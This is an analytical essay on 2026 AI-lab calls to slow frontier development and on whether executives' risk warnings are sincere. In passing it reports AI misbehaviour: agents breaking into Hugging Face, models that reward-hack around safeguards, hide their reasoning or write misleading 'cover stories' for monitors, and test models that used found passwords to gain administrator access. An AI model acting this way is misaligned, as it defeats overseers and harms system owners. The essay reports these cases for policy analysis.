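Around 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were racing anyway because they thought no competitor would be as careful. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.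 A second former Anthropic researcher spoke out in the same period.

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written, so the company could hardly dismiss Coxon as someone who had lost an argument, as companies often can with a departing critic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes both. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

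Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is his impression, not a survey finding. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders already believed in the danger and didn't need employees to persuade them. They still had to decide how much to say about it and what to do.

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's posts. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. This gave executives who wanted something milder than a pause a good reason to propose it quickly.

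### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It had done little damage, but he thought a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

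The two reasons depend on each other. If AI were improving slowly, Anthropic and its competitors could study and correct July's failures before more powerful models arrived. Faster progress would also have been less frightening if the agents had behaved well. Amodei also asked every frontier company to act as though the incident had happened to it, because other companies, including Anthropic, had had milder ones.

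He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models, as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
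2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The evaluators are supposed to make the other steps possible by confirming to each company that its rivals are slowing down too. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

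In the second step, competitors would agree to hold back a product, which may break competition law even if they do it for safety. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let the companies talk. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, so the companies could get permission in America but have no equivalent in Europe.

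Many people asked for a pause in 2023, and Amodei still thinks it would have made little sense. He argues that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Learning about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now, because current models show researchers both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

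This is LeCun's argument about the turbojet, except that Amodei thinks the engine now exists. The argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for everything else his plan requires. Governments could have drafted a competition waiver, trained inspectors or started talking to Beijing in 2023 without a more capable chatbot, and the extra time would have helped.

It also differs from the argument he made in January 2026. He called substantial slowing untenable then because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on, and he didn't say that researchers would waste the time. His January objection still applied in September, and his answer was to coordinate with competitors and keep advanced chips away from China, so that the democracies could slow down without losing their lead.

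### Altman, Musk, Trump and Beijing

Altman agreed the same day. He wrote that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside the company for weeks. That weekend he added that companies should start coordinating without waiting for legislation. He wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but that pacing did not mean stopping. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept that promise, because outsiders can't know how fast it could otherwise have gone.

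Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post didn't commit his company xAI to any specific action. Satya Nadella welcomed a milder version of pacing, while Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg didn't want a coordinated slowdown.

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown on 13 September, days after CEOs called for one. He told reporters that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next morning he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that he also mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and said the government already had tremendous power over AI companies.

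Trump's reply mattered because Amodei's second step needs the federal government's permission. Trump had rejected the talk of a slowdown, but about two weeks later he hosted the White House signing of the safety accord, which promised audits.

Beijing objected instead to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and to his call for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A foreign ministry spokesman replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, quote a more useful objection from Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation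 on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

Amodei could answer that the two sides need not trust each other to share information about accidents, as hostile powers have done before. During the Chinese leader's state visit later that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded it. But a hotline does much less than an agreed limit on how fast either country develops AI, and Lee's question is hardest to answer for such a limit.

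### Doubts about the unreleased models

In November the pressure from employees shifted to unreleased models. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

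The sources described two technical causes. First, more capable models get better at reward hacking, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Second, researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for whoever was checking. If the sources are right, the companies were losing a main method of catching reward hacking.

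Some employees thought the faults were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only products built on them.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back, even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

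Anthropic is right about internal models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had never released, so a rule against releasing it would not have protected Hugging Face. An internal model may also be more dangerous in one respect, because a company would naturally use it to help build its next model.

Two dozen unnamed people are a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and "many" could mean almost any number. Several of the employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which conflicts with Marks's view in September that senior people worried most. Both could be right if he meant senior researchers at Anthropic and they meant business executives, or executives at OpenAI.

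### From evaluators to a speed limit

Amodei published the second part of his essay about a week after the *Axios* report. He now wanted a federal law and set out five principles for it. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and allow embedded evaluators. A speed limit would stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, which the 2009 panel had called an intelligence explosion. The last principle was pacing.

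He wanted the federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also said that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both points. But he objected to the race to the top, because he thinks even the precautions Anthropic wants its competitors to copy are badly inadequate.

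Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, highlighted the delay that the company's spokesperson had mentioned six days earlier. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, acting on the September commitment it could carry out alone. OpenAI had moved in the same direction. Its chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development that month, and Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while.

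In January, Amodei had mostly wanted laws that made companies disclose more, but in November he wanted one that limited their speed. He still thinks stopping AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### What moved the executives?

Amodei was already worried about AI before the Hugging Face break-in. Six months earlier, in January, Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reported that he saw a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, implying that they should act faster. He didn't argue in public that AI should slow down until after July, so the summer's events changed the remedy he proposed and not his opinion of the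 danger.

The incident is the best explanation for Altman's change of language. He first spoke of pacing about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and he gave the escaped models as a reason. The timing fits Amodei less well, since he wrote his essay another six weeks later, although he had signed the employees' statement in July. Faster progress was also the reason its signatories gave. They had probably begun work on the statement before the disclosure, because agreeing on a text and collecting more than a thousand names at competing companies in a week would be difficult.

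The effects of AI progress and the incident are hard to separate because both came in the same summer, and a weaker model couldn't have broken into Hugging Face. Still, progress alone had not been enough earlier in the year. In a January essay, Amodei described AI writing almost all the code of some strong engineers and expected further acceleration, but he rejected slowing down.

Employees had more influence on the words and the date. Amodei took his title and his central term from the July statement, and linked to it. His essay appeared about four days after Coxon's resignation, in a week when the subject had more public attention than ever. But he is unlikely to have worked out a three-part plan and arranged a commitment on evaluators in four days, and Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. So Coxon probably didn't cause the announcements, but may have brought them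 forward.

Employees also have unusual bargaining power in this industry. According to Amodei, companies copy a safety practice when recruits say it influenced their choice of employer. If a company's chief scientist has signed a public statement on pacing, its chief executive can't easily call the idea absurd without starting a dispute that could help competitors recruit the company's staff.

The remaining explanation is financial. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that a race to build the biggest models at a cost of billions "may not be the best sales pitch". A slowdown that everyone joins would also do the leaders little commercial harm, because nobody would overtake them. Amodei likewise writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

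Approaching share offerings do not explain the order of events well, however. Anthropic filed confidentially for an offering in June, and in September it was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. OpenAI was moving away from a listing. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Altman called a market debut "ill-advised". Yet both companies called for the same thing on the same day. Investors did not welcome the calls either, since AI stocks fell sharply the following Monday.

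Altman's postponement is weaker evidence than it looks. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that he connected it with safety on 12 September. But Nolan had written three days earlier that OpenAI's timetable had already slipped towards the following year. Nolan also reported that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. If Altman's account is right, the company had probably started discussing pacing by then.

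Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta had an incident to disclose, and its chief scientist and head of alignment both signed the July statement. Zuckerberg still declined to join the call for a slower pace. Microsoft had disclosed no such incident and had no share offering ahead, yet Nadella welcomed some form of pacing.

Amodei, Altman and Musk had each said years earlier that AI might be catastrophic. The events of 2026 gave them a reason to accept a remedy they had resisted or left vague. Zuckerberg, who had never shared their view of the danger, responded to much the same events by asking for better audits.

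## Are the executives' warnings sincere?

Many people suspect that technology executives warn of catastrophe because they benefit from doing so. Critics on the left popularized the accusation, and by late 2024 the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance had put forward versions of it, according to *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* The suspicion covers several accusations, and evidence against one doesn't necessarily refute the others. There is good evidence that executives didn't invent the danger to sell AI, but much less evidence that they gain nothing from talking about it.

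### What to look for

Alexander distinguishes accusations of hype, distraction and regulatory capture, and thinks all three are clearly false. People who worry about AI, conversely, suspect executives like Jensen Huang of dismissing the danger to protect their sales.

| Suspicion | How the company would gain | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Customers and investors conclude that AI able to kill everyone can also do office work | Executives warn most when they are raising money |
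| Distraction | Journalists and politicians have less time for plagiarism or water use | Concern about present harms falls when talk of extinction increases |
| Regulatory capture | Only a few big companies can afford to follow the rules | Big companies lobby for strict rules |
| Reassurance | Customers keep buying and governments stay away | Executives play the danger down more as their sales grow |

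An executive could fit any of these descriptions without lying, since people easily believe things that benefit them. The evidence can therefore count against a deliberate strategy, but it can't rule out self-deception.

### Before there was anything to sell

Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology, when he had no product to advertise or competitors to hinder. Altman also gave his 2015 warning before OpenAI was formally founded.

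Private discussions at OpenAI also provide evidence. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* article about Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In a presentation to the company's executives, Hedley outlined how OpenAI might avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. As Hedley remembered it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. A presentation to colleagues would not have served as publicity, and the plan resembles what Amodei proposed publicly nine years later.

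The timing of the warnings matters because a person can hold a belief for years and still choose a profitable moment to voice it. Altman said in June 2015 that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. OpenAI was raising enormous sums in those years, so if he had been using extinction to attract investors, one would expect him to have talked about it more. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* suggests that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation made him more cautious about what he said. That fits the suspicion that executives' reassurances are self-interested, though he may also have become less worried.

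The timing of the companies' warnings in 2026 looks more suspect. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a share offering. Ten days later, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both labs had published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for offerings within the same fortnight. The break-in at Hugging Face came later, so it can't explain those papers. Faster progress in AI could explain them, but so could a wish to impress investors.

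### Who warns and who reassures

The companies with the most AI to sell have mostly not warned of extinction, which suggests that such warnings are not a sales tactic. In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current leader of a big technology firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk, according to *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. His successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, praised the benefits of AI in his 2024 letter to shareholders and didn't mention extinction. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven during the two years after ChatGPT's release, when Nvidia's market value grew eightfold.

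This is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot but weaker evidence about the frontier labs. Microsoft needs customers to trust a product they can already use, whereas a young lab that loses money needs investors to believe that a future product will change the world. Talk of superintelligence might help convince them.

The same evidence fits the suspicion that executives dismiss the danger to protect their sales. The clearest sign of a commercial motive on either side comes from Cade Metz's account of the dinner at which Zuckerberg and his researchers argued with Musk. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm with AI. Zuckerberg may also have wanted the warnings to stop because he thought Musk was wrong.

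The same test of timing should apply to sceptics as to Amodei. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But LeCun rejected the danger for years before running it, although he was working for Meta at the time. If Amodei's early statements are evidence of sincerity, LeCun's are too.

### What people gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later released former staff from the clause that threatened his shares, so he may have lost less than he was prepared to, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. After leaving, he founded a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned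 from Anthropic, according to Alexander.

These resignations are good evidence that people inside the labs believe the warnings, because someone who exaggerates a danger to raise a company's share price doesn't usually give up the shares. The resignations are only indirect evidence of what the executives believe, since executives might repeat their employees' sincere fears for reasons of their own.

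The executives have given up much less. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Amodei could answer that a company needs money to stay at the frontier and influence its competitors. That fits his theory of a race to the top, but it would also justify almost any profitable decision.

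Anthropic's most expensive stand on principle was over how people may use AI. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders will risk business for something they believe in, and it is hard to reconcile with a plan to win favours from the federal government. But it is little evidence of how much the company would sacrifice to keep AI itself under control.

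### Does fear sell AI?

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the best case for suspecting that the warnings are hype, because he doesn't accuse anyone of inventing the danger. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. AI is extremely expensive and its business model is unproven, so investors have to believe the technology will be extraordinarily powerful. Warnings can help convince them, he suggests, because a machine that could wipe out civilisation could surely handle some emails. He adds that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

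The money came after the letter, but it also came after ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people had tried. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors, and that the faster development they funded made more people worry.

Serazio's own research also suggests that companies don't rely on fear in paid advertising. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In some, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter.

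Anthropic reportedly had a more direct pitch for investors. Karpf cites a report that the company saw a potential market of more than $30 trillion. That estimate and the warnings both depend on the belief that AI will soon do most of what people can do. Someone who believes this will naturally expect both enormous revenue and enormous danger. A warning can therefore make the sales pitch more convincing without being part of it, so its benefit to the company is weak evidence of the executive's motive.

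The fall in AI stocks after the September warnings also counts against the hype suspicion, at least in the short run.

### What companies tell investors

American law forbids companies to mislead investors, so their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, are a useful check on executives' speeches. Companies publish a prospectus when they first sell shares to the public and file annual reports once they are listed. Both documents have a section on "risk factors".

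Lawyers write the risk sections of company filings partly for protection, because an investor who loses money can't easily complain about a danger the company described in advance. Mentioning even an unlikely disaster has almost no downside, so a warning in a filing is weak evidence that executives expect the disaster. A statement about something that has already happened is stronger evidence, because the company could be sued if it were false.

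In its prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the organisation share this concern, Nolan reports. The company writes that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also doubts that any single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI accident, and says the whole insurance industry may be unable to.

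The prospectus is also more specific about past failures than most speeches. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

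Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus of Meta, then called Facebook. The length is limited evidence of concern about AI safety, because many of the words cover ordinary business problems, such as Anthropic's commitments to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. Mills also gives a figure of 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers rather than chatbots.

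Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's prospectus played the danger down "quite a lot". He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as a routine technical matter. This gives some reason to doubt that Amodei's warnings are hype. If they were a pitch to investors, the prospectus would be the obvious place to emphasize them, but it is more restrained than his essays.

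It is also awkward for Amodei. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A month later, Amodei called for a legal limit on the same process. The positions are compatible if the limit applies to every competitor, and Anthropic evidently told investors that it would not slow down alone. But someone who had read only the essays might have expected the company to be more willing to slow down first.

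Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is really about the law, which requires a company to tell investors what could happen to their money. Under that requirement, an accident that kills members of the public matters because it could lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

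The large software firms' filings are closer to the responsible AI tradition. In the AI risk factor of its July 2026 annual report, Microsoft warns of biased data, offensive or inaccurate answers, and users who become dependent on AI companions. It notes that people may need to oversee autonomous agents, but doesn't discuss extinction or a permanent loss of control there. Less than two months later, it published draft rules forbidding its models to resist shutdown. In the corresponding part of its February 2026 report, Alphabet lists problems such as discrimination, privacy, cybersecurity and child safety, although Google DeepMind had added deceptive alignment to its safety framework a year earlier.

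Neither company necessarily misled anyone. A lawsuit over a biased product is much more likely than a catastrophe, and investors can't protect themselves from human extinction by buying other shares. But the filings suggest that loss of control had not become an ordinary business concern at these firms, even though their researchers were testing for it.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned any AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in the 2024 filings, but many used generic wording or gave few details about their response. Such mentions are now so common that they are weak evidence of what a company believes.

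Executives can also talk about AI differently to different audiences. In a filing, Musk's company SpaceX, which owns xAI, warned investors about the Grok chatbot's "Spicy" mode for sexual images and its "Unhinged" voice, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the filing also mentioned an investigation by Ireland's data protection regulator. These are more immediate problems for shareholders than the 20 percent chance of annihilation that Musk has talked about elsewhere. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Six months later, announcing Meta's annual results, he said he was looking forward to "advancing personal superintelligence for people around the world".

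### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Lennard (2026) made a similar criticism in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published two days after Amodei's essay on pacing. She does not guess what the executives believe, because she says talk of existential risk is convenient for them either way. She also finds the timing suspicious, since people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI.

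Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes people care less about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the results for something that happens to fit.

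The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

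The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment they rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

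The second experiment produced one contrary result. People who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been due to chance.

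The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that frightening people about AI's future dangers makes them forget the present ones. They tell us less about the version that Lennard and *Nature* mean, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a parliament has limited time to address them. The participants also answered after reading five headlines, not after years of news coverage.

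*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Bengio's international review did narrow its scope in 2026, when it dropped bias, privacy and copyright. Other bodies can still study those subjects, so the change doesn't show that anyone neglected them as a result.

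Deliberately using the warnings as a distraction would have been a strange strategy in September 2026. People who already dislike data centres are unlikely to feel better about them after hearing that the AI running in them might kill everyone. The pause that Bernie Sanders proposed in response would also cost the companies far more than a dispute over water use.

### Laws and campaign money

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American senators that a government agency should license the most powerful AI models. This was the best early evidence for the suspicion that AI companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors, since a licence is easier to get for a company that already has lawyers and a safety team. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If he had proposed licensing to protect OpenAI from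 competitors, he dropped the idea as those competitors were catching up.

California's SB 1047 is a better test because companies had to take a position on a specific bill. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most small competitors would have been exempt. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, although on the capture theory one might have expected Google and OpenAI to welcome it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic eventually leaned towards it.

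OpenAI's public statements and private lobbying also differed in Europe. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation, *Time* reported that the company had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The officials had been considering stricter rules for general-purpose AI. Two years later the European Union published a voluntary code to help companies comply with its AI Act, including a safety chapter on severe risks such as loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

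A company's position often follows from what it sells. A reader's comment on *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* cites research on two Microsoft partners that lobbied for different policies. GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which depends on open-source programmers, wanted exemptions for open-source AI. OpenAI, which sold access to closed models, argued that models above a certain level of ability should not be open. Either argument could be right, but each suited the business of the company that made it.

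Known campaign funding against strict AI rules exceeds funding for them. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised donations, opposes separate AI laws in each state and prefers a single, lighter national framework. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, part of a rival network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

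Regulatory capture is a poor description of the industry as a whole, because its largest companies have mostly tried to avoid binding rules. Judging by its record, OpenAI seems more likely to want to be left alone than to want rules that only it could follow. Anthropic's record is harder to interpret, because the company might have supported the same bills and given money to the same fund whether it was sincere or scheming.

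### Sincere and still profitable

Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes but is the wrong person to set the pace of AI. His argument is the hardest for the companies to answer, because evidence of sincerity doesn't affect it. He writes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he considered the leader in the AI race, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. For example, a requirement that every lab adopt the tests Anthropic already runs would cost Anthropic almost nothing and its competitors a great deal.

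This advantage doesn't make the tests a bad idea. Any rule that demands care will favour a company that is already careful, just as a law requiring seat belts favours a carmaker that already fits them. But the benefit to Anthropic is a reason for someone else to check which tests are needed and whether the list leaves out anything Anthropic would find inconvenient.

Karpf is most persuasive when he asks who would pay embedded evaluators, and how much. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned similar salaries from the same investors would hardly be independent, while those who earned a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud. Amodei's own example was bank supervisors,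 but they have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can punish banks that misbehave.

By November Amodei was asking for a federal law requiring evaluators, which addresses part of Karpf's criticism. But Karpf objects more broadly to letting the industry design its own regulation at all. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable under existing law. Liability is better suited to the harms Lennard writes about than to an irreversible catastrophe.

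Alexander and Karpf therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander argues that the warnings aren't a corporate plot, while Karpf argues that a corporation shouldn't decide what to do about them. An engineer at a chemical plant may be the first to notice a leak and may report it honestly, but the town would still want its own inspector. The same reasoning applies to Huang and Zuckerberg. They may be equally honest in saying that no coordinated slowdown is needed, but their companies would benefit if governments agreed.

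Banking also suggests an answer to Karpf's question about pay. The main federal supervisor of America's national banks gets its budget from compulsory fees on those banks, which can't choose their supervisor or stop paying if they dislike its findings. Congress could fund AI evaluators the same way, though it would still need to find people who understand frontier models and would work for much less than the labs would pay.
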